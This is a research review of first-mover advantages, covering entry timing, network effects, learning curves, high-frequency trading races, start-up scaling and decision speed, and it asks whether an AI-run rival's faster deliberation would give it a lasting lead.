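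Kubilay Cirik and Richard Makadok argue in *First-Mover Advantages Versus First-Mover Benefits* (2023) that the standard comparison, between a pioneer and its followers, is the wrong one. To learn how moving first affected a firm, researchers would need to compare it with the same firm if it had not pioneered. UCLA Anderson Review describes this approach as a possible fix for the selection problem.

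Comparing a pioneer with its rival can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing it with how it would have done as a follower. Suppose a strong firm would earn 90 by pioneering and 100 by following, while its weaker rival would earn 50 as a follower. If the strong firm pioneers, it earns 40 more than its rival, and a researcher would record a first-mover advantage, even though the firm would have earned 10 more by following. Now suppose a small firm would earn 60 by pioneering and 40 by following, and a large rival that follows it would earn 80. The researcher would record a disadvantage of 20, although the small firm gained 20 by going first.

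A firm can't both pioneer and follow in the same market, so researchers have to estimate how it would have done in the other role. They could compare pioneers with firms that planned to be first but lost the chance by accident, such as through a delayed permit or a fire at a supplier. Such cases are rare, and most studies simply compare firms that entered first with firms that entered later.

Similarly, the useful way to estimate how much an early move contributed to an AI-run rival's success would be to compare its results with how the same firm would have done if it had entered later.

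### The state of the field

Lieberman and Montgomery, whose 1988 review started much of this research, returned to the subject for the last time in 2013. Researchers still disagreed about whether to measure profit, market share or survival, over what period, and when a market begins, and their samples still left out important firms. Lieberman and Montgomery wrote of "several elephants in the room that nobody wants to talk about". In the same journal issue, *Entry-timing strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) proposed a common framework for future studies, and research turned towards the conditions under which moving first is an advantage.

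Lieberman once tried an empirical study of 1990s internet companies. He gave up when he ran into the difficulties he had described in 1988, such as deciding whether a firm that enters two days after another is also a first mover. He told UCLA Anderson Review in 2026 that some of the questions perhaps cannot be resolved. He believes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", because so many of them disappear and never enter the data. He thinks being first is better in some circumstances, and that luck matters more than researchers like to admit.

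His verdict is more negative than the published evidence. In their 2012 chapter, he and Montgomery described market share advantages as fairly common and the results for profit and survival as mixed. His newer statement relies on his judgement about pioneers that nobody has counted. Golder and Tellis give it some support, because they studied only categories that became well established and so missed firms that pioneered products nobody wanted. But followers into those markets also lose money and go uncounted, so even a full count of failed pioneers would have to be compared with a matching count of failed followers.

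The rewards of pioneering are also uneven, which an average doesn't show. In the 16 post-war categories that Golder and Tellis examined, pioneers led for an average of 12 years, but the median was only five, because a few of them led for much longer. Golder and Tellis suggest that firms may rush to be first in pursuit of these rare, large prizes. An investor with money in many start-ups can chase them, but a company whose survival depends on one product may prefer a safer second place, even if the average return is lower.

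The average also doesn't show when a particular firm should enter. If inventive companies go first and companies with large factories follow, and each has chosen well, the two groups might earn the same average profit, even though either would earn less by switching to the other's strategy. In line with this, Lieberman recommends that the giants of an industry follow quickly and that small start-ups pioneer a market, or at least a niche.

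The historical record counts against the idea that a late start is usually fatal. In 32 of the 36 categories where Golder and Tellis could identify the pioneer, the current leader was a later entrant. On average, current leaders had entered 20 years after the pioneer, or 11 years after in the post-war categories. Those delays are far longer than the weeks or months a board might spend deliberating. Many other late entrants doubtless failed, and the leaders often had better products or more money to commit, but a firm with those strengths could enter years late and still come to lead its market.

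## When do followers overtake first movers?

Followers often overtake a pioneer when the technology changes quickly, because they can start with a newer version of it. They also do well against pioneers that launch before their suppliers are ready, or that lack the skills and money to defend a lead.

### How quickly the technology and the market change

In 2005 Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla complained in *Harvard Business Review* that the studies for and against first-mover advantage cancelled each other out. They looked for an explanation in the market rather than in the firm. In their models, UCLA Anderson Review reports, pioneers had better odds when the market evolved slowly and there were no important advances in technology. In their full study, published in 2007, they treat the technology and the market separately and argue that rapid change in either tends to remove the advantage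 of entering early.

Fast technological change helps followers because a pioneer builds its factories, trains its staff and signs up its customers around its first version, while a later entrant can start with a better one and has nothing to write off. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, was a successful pioneer of minicomputers but failed when personal computers disrupted that market.

Followers can leapfrog a pioneer most easily when customers agree on what makes a product better. Most buyers of memory chips want more capacity for their money, so a pioneer with an outdated chip has little to offer them. Where tastes differ, a pioneer can keep the customers who like its version. Lieberman and Montgomery therefore think pioneers are most vulnerable where products improve rapidly and customers want much the same thing.

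Jaime Gomez, Lanzolla and Juan Maicas tested the theory in 2016 on European mobile phone operators. The pioneers of second-generation (2G) networks had an advantage in market share and profit, but lost it when third-generation (3G) networks arrived. Gomez and Maicas had earlier found that switching costs helped explain why early entrants did well in European telecommunications. The new networks may have ended the pioneers' lead by giving customers a reason to reconsider their operator.

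That result comes from one change of technology in one industry, where firms need a government licence to use the airwaves and few can enter. The pioneers also stayed in business, though they lost an advantage. But the result fits other evidence. Giarratana and Fosfuri found no first-mover advantage in security software, where technology and demand change constantly. A survey by Fosfuri and colleagues lists several more studies in which rapid technical change made early leads very hard to keep. Suarez and Lanzolla co-wrote the survey, so they were partly assessing support for their own idea.

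Technical change may also help to explain why pioneers' profits eventually fall behind, because older equipment is a bigger handicap when each new generation of machines is much better than the last. Boulding and Christen, who found that pattern in profits in 2003, looked for its causes in a 2008 study. They tested three possible sources of lower costs for pioneers (production experience, early access to inputs and the best market position) and three of higher costs (imitation by followers, older equipment and a focus on demand). The data supported five of the six, although the benefit of the best market position appeared only in consumer goods.

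The evidence is less consistent for fast-changing markets than for fast-changing technologies. Szymanski and colleagues (1995) found in the PIMS data that pioneers gained more market share in faster-growing markets, the opposite of what Suarez and Lanzolla's argument might suggest. Cui and Lui found the same in China, but no such benefit for profit. These results don't refute the theory, since sales growth is only one way a market can change, but they do mean that its claim about technology is better supported than its claim about markets.

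### Waiting for other companies' products

A pioneer with an excellent product can still launch too early. In Adner and Kapoor's study, some firms launched chip-printing machines before the masks (which carry the circuit pattern) and coatings were ready. Other companies develop the masks and coatings, so the machine maker doesn't control when they will be good enough.

A head start effectively begins only when customers can use the product. Suppose a machine maker launches two years before its rival, but the masks take another 18 months to perfect. Its useful lead is then only six months, and the rival has had those 18 months to improve its own design. A firm can make the same calculation for its own launch by identifying which part of the system will be ready last.

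The answer can also show how much a quick decision is worth. If a supplier needs another year regardless, a company that deliberates for three months may lose nothing, provided it can finish its own work by the time the supplier is ready. An AI-run rival that committed on the first day would still have to wait for the same masks. An early start is worth more when the difficulties are in the pioneer's own product, because it gives the pioneer more time to solve problems that its rivals must solve too.

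### When network effects help the pioneer

Srinivasan and colleagues (2004) studied 45 office products and consumer durables and found that, on average, pioneers survived for a shorter time where network effects were stronger. The pioneer has the first chance to build a large group of users, but it has to survive until enough people have bought. A likely reason this is hard is that buyers wait for one another, since the first person to buy a fax machine has nobody to send a fax to.

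Network effects lengthened pioneers' survival when the product was more radical or more technologically intense. They also helped larger pioneers more than smaller ones, and larger firms can presumably fund more years of weak sales.

Wang and colleagues (2010) found that how pioneers fared against followers depended heavily on compatibility, both between competing products and between successive generations of a product. When competing products didn't work together, as with HP and Canon printer cartridges, but each new generation worked with the previous one, stronger network effects gave pioneers a greater survival advantage. Where network effects were extremely weak, pioneers in this position were worse off than followers.

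Stronger network effects instead reduced the pioneer's advantage when competing products worked together but a new generation didn't work with the old one. This makes sense because a follower's customers can use the network that the pioneer has built, and the next generation makes that network obsolete.

A large group of users protects a pioneer only if users who switch to a competitor lose access to the rest of the group. A firm that gained its users a few months early by deciding quickly would lose much of the benefit once a regulator or its own customers made it open the network to competitors.

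### Entering before the industry settles on a design

A dominant design is the version of a product that most of an industry eventually adopts. Christensen and colleagues (1998) found that firms in their sample had higher survival rates if they entered during the three years before the dominant design emerged, a period they called the "window of learning". Firms that enter then can learn from the early experiments and still have time to build skills before competition turns to price and scale.

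Suarez, Stine Grodal and Aleksis Gotsopoulos similarly found in 2015 that entering during a window of opportunity is a more reliable way to gain an advantage than being first.

Such a window is much easier to identify afterwards than at the time. While firms are still experimenting, nobody knows which design will win or whether the industry will settle on one at all. To plan its entry for three years before the dominant design emerges, a firm would have to predict when that will happen.

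Three years is also a long time compared with most deliberations. A company that recognised the opportunity near the start and took six months to decide could still enter with most of the window left. Failing to notice the opportunity for two years would be far more harmful. An AI-run rival might notice it earlier, but that would be an advantage in judgement rather than in decision speed.

### Strong pioneers and weak ones

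Franco and colleagues (2009) found that early entry into the hard-disk industry benefited only companies with strong technology. Early entrants with weak technology were less likely to survive than other kinds of firm, including late entrants. Lieberman (2007) found something similar among internet companies, where early movers with patents, his measure of technological ability, were more likely to survive.

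Experience in a neighbouring industry also helps. Klepper and Simons (2000) found that American television manufacturers that had already made radios survived more often than new companies. The larger and more experienced firms entered earlier and dominated the industry throughout its history. Because of the selection problem, their dominance doesn't show that entering early helped them.

Experience in an older market doesn't always help a pioneer. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, pioneers that had sold the previous product for the same need survived for less time than those that hadn't. A company replacing its own product may hesitate to make it obsolete, which is one cause of incumbent inertia. Television makers, by contrast, could use what they knew about radio without giving up their radio business.

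Lieberman and Montgomery also note that order of entry generally affects performance less than price and advertising do. A follower with enough money can therefore make up for entering late.

### Competitors arrive sooner than they used to

The average time before a competitor entered a pioneer's market fell from almost 33 years to 3.4 during the twentieth century. In *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) attributed this mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between companies, which reduced the first mover's cost advantage. The growth of markets also contributed. Know-how can spread when employees change jobs, researchers publish, or a competitor takes a product apart. Mansfield (1985) found that detailed information about new products and processes tended to leak within about a year of a product's introduction.

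Agarwal and Gort studied only major innovations, so their average may not apply to ordinary products. A competitor can also enter a market without overtaking the pioneer. Vakratsas and colleagues (2003) found that followers entered faster in newer product categories, but that this didn't completely overcome the pioneer's advantage.

Rapid technical change makes the pioneer's lead easier to overturn, but it also gives each follower less time to profit from a copy.

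In the earlier example of a product that needs three years of development, a copy made at the average pace of imitation that Mansfield measured goes on sale 2.1 years after the original. If the technology lasts for ten years, the follower has 7.9 years of sales, and three extra months of deliberation use up about 3% of that time. If the technology lasts for only three years, the follower has 0.9 years, and the same delay uses up about 28%. If it lasts for two years, the copy is obsolete before it goes on sale.

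In that last case, the follower would do better to skip the current product and work on its successor. There it may even start level with the pioneer, unless the pioneer's experience carries over between generations, as Samsung's did in memory chips. Fast change therefore makes copying less profitable and gives latecomers more chances to leapfrog. A company that deliberates slowly has less time to use each chance, but missing one is less likely to be fatal.

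This result weakens the claim that one early move gives an AI-run rival a lasting lead. It offers less reassurance to a company that is late every time. If product generations become shorter than the company's strategy cycle, it will always be selling an older product and will survive only if enough customers are content with one.

### How long AI developers keep a lead

The companies now developing AI models can show how long a lead lasts when the technology improves every few months. People still make these companies' main strategic choices, so the example isn't evidence of how an AI-run company would fare against a human-run one.

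One way to measure how far followers lag is to compare proprietary models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

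Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks AI models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

The lag is often longer in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as proprietary models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a newer model and Epoch AI's own cyber index in October 2026, and found a lag near the top of the institute's four-to-seven-month range.

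| Source | What it compares | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months; 6 months for the best American model |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures depend partly on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later, the same model was 93 days behind. The lag shrinks again when the next open-weight model comes out. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. The true lags may be longer, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models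 they had not released.

A company might spend about three months deliberating over one large decision, so in this industry a slow decision could double a follower's three-month lag. But being months behind has not driven the open-weight developers out of the market, and Amazon released Ergo as recently as 1 December.

Open-weight developers have followed closely without taking the lead. On AISI's cyber tests, the most capable models have consistently been proprietary. The lead changes more often among the largest proprietary developers. On 23 October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, level with a model Anthropic had released in early September. Less than three weeks later, *The Epoch Brief* reported a new record for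 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

A longer record comes from CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026), which the consultancy RBB Economics wrote for the Computer & Communications Industry Association. According to the association's announcement, Jones (2026), *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*, first place on a popular coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months, about once every seven weeks. The association represents technology firms, and the study recommends against broad, pre-emptive regulation of the market, so its choice of evidence deserves some caution. The count also doesn't show how many companies held first place, since two rivals could have traded it back and forth.

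### Why AI customers can leave

A technical lead is worth more if customers stay after a rival catches up. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, interviewed in *Who’ll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), doubts that AI companies can count on this. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but someone who uses Claude loses nothing if a friend prefers ChatGPT, and so far it has been relatively easy to switch between the two. Furman thinks investors are valuing AI companies as though one of them will take most of the market, as happened in internet search and social networking, but he considers that outcome far from certain.

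Furman also questions how many customers need the best model. A car that can do 500 miles an hour is no more useful to most drivers than one that can do 100. The strongest model might matter for cybersecurity and some advanced research, while everyone else could use a much weaker one. Furman makes an exception for national security, where second best may not be enough. If he is right, a company could trail by several months indefinitely and still have plenty of customers.

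The best evidence on consumer behavior comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which tracks subscriptions to four large AI providers using card payments by 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. Annual customer retention ranged from 20% to 45% across the major providers, lower than for many other subscription products. Some of the customers who left probably stopped paying for AI altogether, but switching rose around major model releases, which suggests that many subscribers follow the best product.

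Egan and colleagues also used the payments to model demand, and found that consumers were very sensitive to price and had only weak preferences for a particular provider compared with their taste for AI in general. A pioneer is easy to overtake in these conditions, because customers largely agree on what they want and have little reason to stay loyal.

Business customers also seem willing to switch. In the CCIA study, 78% of companies used at least two families of models, and 59% used three or more. The three largest American model developers' combined share of usage fell from about 72% to 29% between June 2025 and June 2026 on one large gateway, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Gateway customers can switch models unusually easily, so this fall probably overstates how quickly the whole market is changing.

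OpenAI's position among consumers is the main evidence on the other side. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in 2023. In April 2026, 2.9% of American consumers paid for a product from at least one of the four providers, 2.4% paid for one from OpenAI, and 0.5% paid for one from Anthropic. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI therefore had more than four in five of the paying customers.

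OpenAI can keep a large lead despite low retention if it attracts new subscribers, or wins back old ones, faster than its rivals do. Many people may think of ChatGPT first, which would be an example of the place in customers' minds that Lieberman and Montgomery count as a scarce asset. If more than half of subscribers leave each year, OpenAI has to keep replacing them to hold its lead. Anthropic's share had been growing in the months before April.

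Consumer subscriptions give an incomplete picture of the companies, because they brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's, which sells mainly to businesses. They could still have a lasting effect on model quality. Egan and colleagues point out that AI companies generally don't train their models on business customers' data, so a company with more consumers may have more material for improving its next model.

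Researchers disagree about how open the generative AI market will remain. Harvard D3, summarising a 2025 article by Asoni and colleagues, suggests that it may stay open to competition for longer than the internet markets of the 2000s did. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect it to be concentrated, because a few established firms will control the specialised infrastructure and capabilities that a newcomer needs. That control could explain why the lead moves among a handful of companies while others remain months behind. If so, the leaders' advantage would come from their resources, and a newcomer without them would gain little by deciding faster.

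Egan and colleagues note that consumers care enough about quality to give real market power to a developer whose models became much better than anyone else's. *Superintelligence Strategy* imagines such a lead, with automated research letting the leader pull further ahead with each generation. Up to April 2026, however, the leading providers' models had converged in ability.

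## How much is a head start worth, and what does haste cost?

In the few markets where researchers have estimated the value of a head start, an extra year is worth a percentage point or two of market share. An AI-run rival that gains only the time a human-run firm spends deliberating will be ahead by hours, weeks or months, which by these estimates would usually be worth much less than a point. Stock exchanges are an exception, where a lead of a few millionths of a second can win all the profit at stake. Hurrying also causes losses, which can exceed what the head start earns.

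### What an extra year is worth

Most studies of pioneers record only the order of entry. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* (Huff and Robinson, 1994) also measured the years between entries, in 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods. Longer head starts went with larger market-share advantages, whether Huff and Robinson counted the years since the pioneer's entry or only those since the previous brand's. Lieberman and Montgomery report a similar pattern among 379 subsidiaries of multinational advertising agencies in 43 developing markets, where later entrants had smaller shares.

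The pioneer's advantage faded slowly. Huff and Robinson's market-share data date from about 1983. By then, second brands had caught up with the pioneer in markets that began before 1957, according to *First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets* (Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban, 1994). In markets that began between 1960 and 1974, second brands' shares were still about 20% smaller than the pioneer's. Third and later brands had not caught up even in the older markets.

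The clearest estimate of what a year's head start is worth comes from drugs. Hurwitz and Caves studied 56 drugs whose patents had expired and estimated that another year of effective patent life, roughly the time a drug is on sale before copies become legal, was worth about 1.6 percentage points of market share. If the effect is proportional to time, a three-month head start is worth 0.4 of a point and a one-week head start about 0.03.

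Drug pioneers did far better than this figure would suggest. In a sample of 29 drugs, the original makers kept an average of 63% of the market after their patents expired, even though they charged more than twice as much as generic makers. Ten extra years at 1.6 points each would account for only 16 points. Bond and Lean, who studied two American drug markets, concluded that the main advantage was doctors' preference for brand names they already knew. But drug companies usually have years of protected sales to win that preference, so their success doesn't show what a lead of a few weeks would do.

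*Investigating the Relationship Between Time in Market and Pioneering Advantage* (Brown and Lattin, 1994) argues that a brand gains from its time on the market as well as from its order of entry. Robinson and colleagues give the model's predictions for a market where the second and third brands enter five and 20 years after the pioneer. When the market is 25 years old, the predicted market shares are 41% for the pioneer, 36% for the second brand and 24% for the third. In the very long run, they approach 36%, 33% and 31%.

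In this example, a pioneer with a five-year head start is only five points ahead of its closest rival after two decades of competition. More than half of that gap never closes, because the model includes a permanent reward for having been first. Taken literally, the model implies that a brand would earn the same reward for entering one day early, which seems implausible because customers would barely notice so short a lead.

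Some evidence suggests that a short lead can matter. Tufano examined 58 financial innovations and found that the investment banks that created them had only a brief monopoly and did not charge especially high prices during it. He also found that these banks kept a larger share of the market in the long run. The selection problem applies here, since a bank that can invent such products may also be better at selling them.

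Buying habits can also settle quickly. Kalyanaram and Urban studied eight categories of consumer goods that began in the 1980s, including microwave popcorn and wine coolers, and found that a second brand typically reached 89% of its long-term share within eight weeks. In a market like that, a pioneer with a two-month lead could win over many of the first buyers before it had any competition.

A follower can make up for entering late by advertising much more or by offering a better product. Urban and colleagues estimated that to match the pioneer's share, the second brand in a category would have to keep spending 3.4 times as much on advertising, or have a product that earned 36% more preference from the consumers who considered it. Robinson and colleagues doubt that a typical second brand could profit from advertising on that scale. They think a better product is more promising, though major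 improvements get harder to find as a market matures.

### How a head start lowers costs

A firm that starts production early also learns to make its product more cheaply. Suppose the cost of each unit falls by 20% every time a firm doubles the total number of units it has made, a common rule of thumb for manufacturing. Two firms produce at the same constant rate, but one started a year earlier. At the end of the follower's first year, the pioneer has made twice as many units, so its costs are 20% lower. By the end of the follower's tenth year, the pioneer has been producing for 11 years, and its costs are only 3% lower.

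In general, the pioneer's cost advantage is

1 − (1 + L/t)^(−0.32),

where L is the length of the head start and t is how long the follower has been producing. The exponent comes from the 20% fall in cost, since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8.

| Head start | After the follower's first year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 20% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Three months | 6.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
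| One week | 0.6% | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| One day | 0.09% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The advantage depends on how long the head start is compared with the time the follower has had to learn. A one-week lead also gives a 20% advantage, but only at the end of the follower's first week. That lead could matter for a product that sells for only a month, but would hardly matter for a car or a chemical.

The example assumes that both firms produce at the same rate, but the rate of production matters more than the starting date. If the pioneer always makes twice as many units a year as the follower, its costs stay at least 20% lower. If the follower makes 10% more than the pioneer, it erases a one-week lead in ten weeks and a one-year lead in ten years. A company that took an extra week to decide on a slightly larger factory could therefore end up ahead. Know-how also leaks to followers, which would shrink all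 the figures in the table.

In the PIMS data, pioneers saved roughly 1% to 2% on purchasing, manufacturing and distribution, and Robinson and colleagues report that these savings added less than one percentage point to pioneers' market share. In principle, a cost advantage of just 0.6% would win the whole market if every customer bought from the cheapest seller and the pioneer could supply them all. The pioneer would then learn faster, which could increase its advantage further, but real customers are less sensitive to price than this assumes.

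### When a tiny lead wins everything

High-frequency trading firms use computers to compete over out-of-date prices. When the price of an American share index jumps in Chicago, related assets elsewhere are briefly still on offer at the old price. Some firms rush to trade at that price, while the firms that made the offers rush to cancel them. Everyone can see the jump, so the outcome depends almost entirely on speed.

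Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured these races using nine weeks of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Unlike ordinary trading records, the messages include failed attempts, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won. Shares in FTSE 100 companies, the largest on the exchange, each had about one race a minute, and races made up about 22% of their trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average prize was only about £2, but across the world's stock markets such prizes add up to around $5 billion a year.

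Such a small lead is decisive because an exchange handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, and only the first trader to accept an offer gets it. Even if several firms with identical equipment receive the news at the same instant, one of them takes all the profit. A firm would learn nothing useful by waiting, because the news is already public.

The same lead could be worth nothing in a frequent batch auction, where the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then processes them together, so that price determines who trades. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would cut the cost of liquidity (roughly what investors pay to trade immediately) by 17%.

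Trading also shows how competition can force firms to buy speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to invest in speed to keep others from exploiting its outdated offers, so they all end up paying for it. Hendrycks expects something similar to happen to decision-making in general.

Yet slower firms have survived. Six firms won 82% of the races in London, but other firms had made about 58% of the offers, by value, that racing traders accepted. In one version of the theory behind the study, a slow firm loses every race over its own offers but earns enough on its other trades to break even.

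People can't compete in these races themselves, because human reactions take roughly a quarter of a second, at least 25,000 times the usual winning margin. But trading firms still depended on people to design their systems. Aquilina and colleagues list microwave links, undersea cables and rooftop sites among the things the race requires, and suggest that skilled staff may matter most.

In nearly every country, patents also go to whoever applies first, even when two companies make the same invention independently. The United States adopted a version of this rule in 2013. A company that applies a day after its rival may get no patent, and may even need the rival's permission to use its own invention.

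Applying as early as possible isn't always best, though. The application has to explain how the invention works, which a company may not yet know in enough detail. Patents also usually last 20 years from the application, so a drug company that applies long before it can sell the drug uses up years of protection during trials, although some countries give part of that time back. Mansfield also found that a patent usually adds little to the cost of copying, so the winner may not get the whole market.

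Few strategic decisions resemble a trading race. Several sellers can share a market, so the second brand of microwave popcorn still finds buyers. A company for sale or a licence to use radio frequencies can't be shared, but the seller often prefers to hold an auction, where the highest bid wins rather than the earliest. A firm can also often learn something useful by waiting. Quick deliberation would help an AI-run rival most when, for example, the owner of a scarce building site will sell to the first buyer who meets the asking price.

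### What it costs to hurry

Some assets, such as skills and reputation, cost more to build quickly. A company that doubles its research staff will seldom learn as much in one year as the original team would have learned in two. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, list these "time compression diseconomies" among the things that determine how easily rivals can imitate a firm. The extra costs help protect a pioneer's lead because followers have to pay them to catch up quickly, but a firm that rushes to become the pioneer has to pay them too.

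Suppose a firm earns an extra $5 million for each month it cuts from a project. Cutting the first month costs $2 million, the second $4 million and the third $7 million. The firm should cut two months. If a rival were close behind and each month were worth $8 million, the firm should cut the third month as well.

Pacheco-de-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung (2015), in *The Right Speed and Its Value*, applied this reasoning to oil and gas facilities, using data from 1996 to 2005. They argue that the best speed differs between firms because some are better at building quickly, and that this ability, rather than being faster than competitors, raises a firm's value. The ability was worth more to firms with good corporate governance, cheaper capital and more productive research.

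*Speed and Tobin's Q* (2008), an early version of the work, estimated that when a firm's own abilities let it complete investments a month faster than the industry norm, its market value was $214.3 million higher on average. A month was about 5% of the normal time, so a typical project took around 20 months. The estimate describes firms that are good at building quickly, so a firm without that ability couldn't expect the same gain from rushing a single refinery.

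Later work suggests that hurrying is often cheaper than researchers had assumed. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, examined 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010. Going faster would have saved money on 88% of the projects and raised costs on the other 12%. Across all projects, finishing a month sooner would have saved an average of $6.3 million. Both findings make sense if each firm has a speed that minimizes its costs and most firms are slower than that.

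A firm in that position could speed up construction without rushing its strategic deliberations, and might even gain time for them. Hawk, Pacheco-de-Almeida and Yeung (2013), in *Fast-Mover Advantages*, studied firms entering the Atlantic market for liquefied natural gas between 1996 and 2007. Firms that could build quickly were able to wait longer before deciding to enter, because rivals were less likely to get there first. Late entrants that could build quickly also tended to do better after entry.

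If one company needs 24 months to build a gas terminal and another needs 30, the first can deliberate six months longer and still open on the same day. So a human-run firm could make up for slow deliberation by implementing its decisions faster, unless its AI-run rival was faster at that too.

Speed has had mixed results in other kinds of expansion, according to studies reviewed by Dykes, Hughes-Morgan and colleagues (2019) in *Organizational speed as a dynamic capability*. Hashai and colleagues found that firms that added alliances rapidly were less profitable, although the harm was smaller if they added them at a regular pace. Chang and Rhee found that the effect of fast expansion abroad depended on whether a firm had spare resources to absorb the risks. Bauer and Matzler found no significant relationship between how quickly merging companies combined their operations and how well they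 performed.

### Start-ups that grow too early

Founders often hear that they must grow before someone copies their idea. The management researcher Saerom (Ronnie) Lee once ran a start-up whose investors gave this advice. Lee told Knowledge at Wharton that the company followed it, spent its cash on growth without thinking carefully about strategy, and eventually failed.

In *When do startups scale?* (2024), Lee and Kim studied how the timing of growth affects start-ups. Scaling early may reduce the risk of imitation, but it increases the risk of committing money to an idea that doesn't work. Since companies don't announce when they begin to scale, Lee and Kim used each start-up's first job posting for a manager or salesperson to mark the start. Their data covered 6.3 million postings from more than 38,000 American start-ups founded after 2010, according to the Strategic Management Society's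 *Ready to scale your startup* (2024).

Lee and Kim found that start-ups that scaled within six to 12 months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail than other start-ups. If 30% of the others failed, for example, 36% to 42% of the early scalers would fail. The researchers also found no evidence that scaling early helped founders sell the company or list it on the stock market.

The link with failure was especially strong for platform companies, according to *Despite the desire to reduce the risk of imitation*, a news report on the study. This fits the finding by Srinivasan and colleagues that pioneers tended to survive for a shorter time where network effects were stronger, even though such effects are the usual reason for telling a platform to grow fast.

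Early scaling may not have caused all of these failures, because impatient founders might hire too soon and also make other mistakes. One plausible cause of the failures is that early scalers were less likely to run experiments such as A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different customers. An AI-run start-up would still have to wait for customers to respond to each version.

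Lieberman and Montgomery describe a similar mistake in the 1990s, when internet companies and their investors raced to be first without thinking carefully about what would protect an early lead. More deliberation might have saved some of them money. But Lee and Kim's data show only when a start-up committed itself to growth, not how long its founders had thought about it. Quick decisions don't always lead to early commitments, since a founder can decide in an afternoon to run a cheap test, or debate for months and then hire too many salespeople.

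## Do organisations that decide faster perform better?

On average, firms that make strategic decisions quickly perform somewhat better than slower ones, though in some conditions faster decisions seem to be worse. This research is more relevant to the argument about AI-run rivals than the research on pioneers, because the order in which firms enter a market does not show how long they deliberated.

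### Eight computer makers

The best-known study is *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989), which covers eight microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees in 1984 and 1985. Technology, demand and competition in the industry were changing so fast that managers often had to work with outdated information. Eisenhardt's team interviewed all the top executives at each firm about one or two major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance. The interviewers asked mainly about dates and events, and Eisenhardt combined the answers into a timeline for each decision.

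Eisenhardt counted the months from the first deliberate action, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act. Four firms took between six weeks and four months over each decision, and the other four took between six and 18 months. The two groups averaged 2.8 and 14 months.

| Firm (pseudonym) | Months to decide | Options considered | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | 3 | 4 | Sales up 50%; sold shares to the public |
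| Forefront | 2 | 3 | Sold shares to the public |
| Promise | 4 | 3 | Sales up 500%; smaller losses |
| Triumph | 1.5 and 1.5 | 4 and 2 | Sales up 50%; broke even |
| Omicron | 12 and 6 | 2 and 2 | New chief executive; sales up 50%; became profitable |
| Neutron | 12 | 2 | Went bankrupt |
| Alpha | 12 | 2 | Sales down 1%; became profitable |
| Presidential | 18 | 2 | Sales down 30%; still losing money |

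The fast teams often used more information than the slow ones. They kept track of orders, cash, engineering milestones and competitors' moves, and held an average of 2.5 regular operations meetings a week, compared with one at the slow firms. Eisenhardt suggests this gave executives a feel for the business, which let them react quickly when a large decision came up. Long forecasts didn't have the same benefit. Omicron's executives spent about six months forecasting technical trends and were among the slow deciders.

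The fast teams also compared more options, and compared them simultaneously. When Zap ran short of cash, its executives negotiated with several possible partners while also considering a share offering, bank loans and venture capital. Their preferred partner withdrew, so the chief executive quickly made a deal with the second choice. Presidential's executives, by contrast, explored a single product for nine months. When that plan collapsed, they spent another five months looking for a new one.

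Fast teams did analyse each option quickly and in less depth. When they disagreed, they first tried to reach consensus. If that failed, the chief executive decided, often with the executive whose department was concerned. Eisenhardt found no sign that fast teams disagreed less or that their chief executives held more power. Alpha's autocratic chief executive worked on a new product largely alone, and the decision still took a year.

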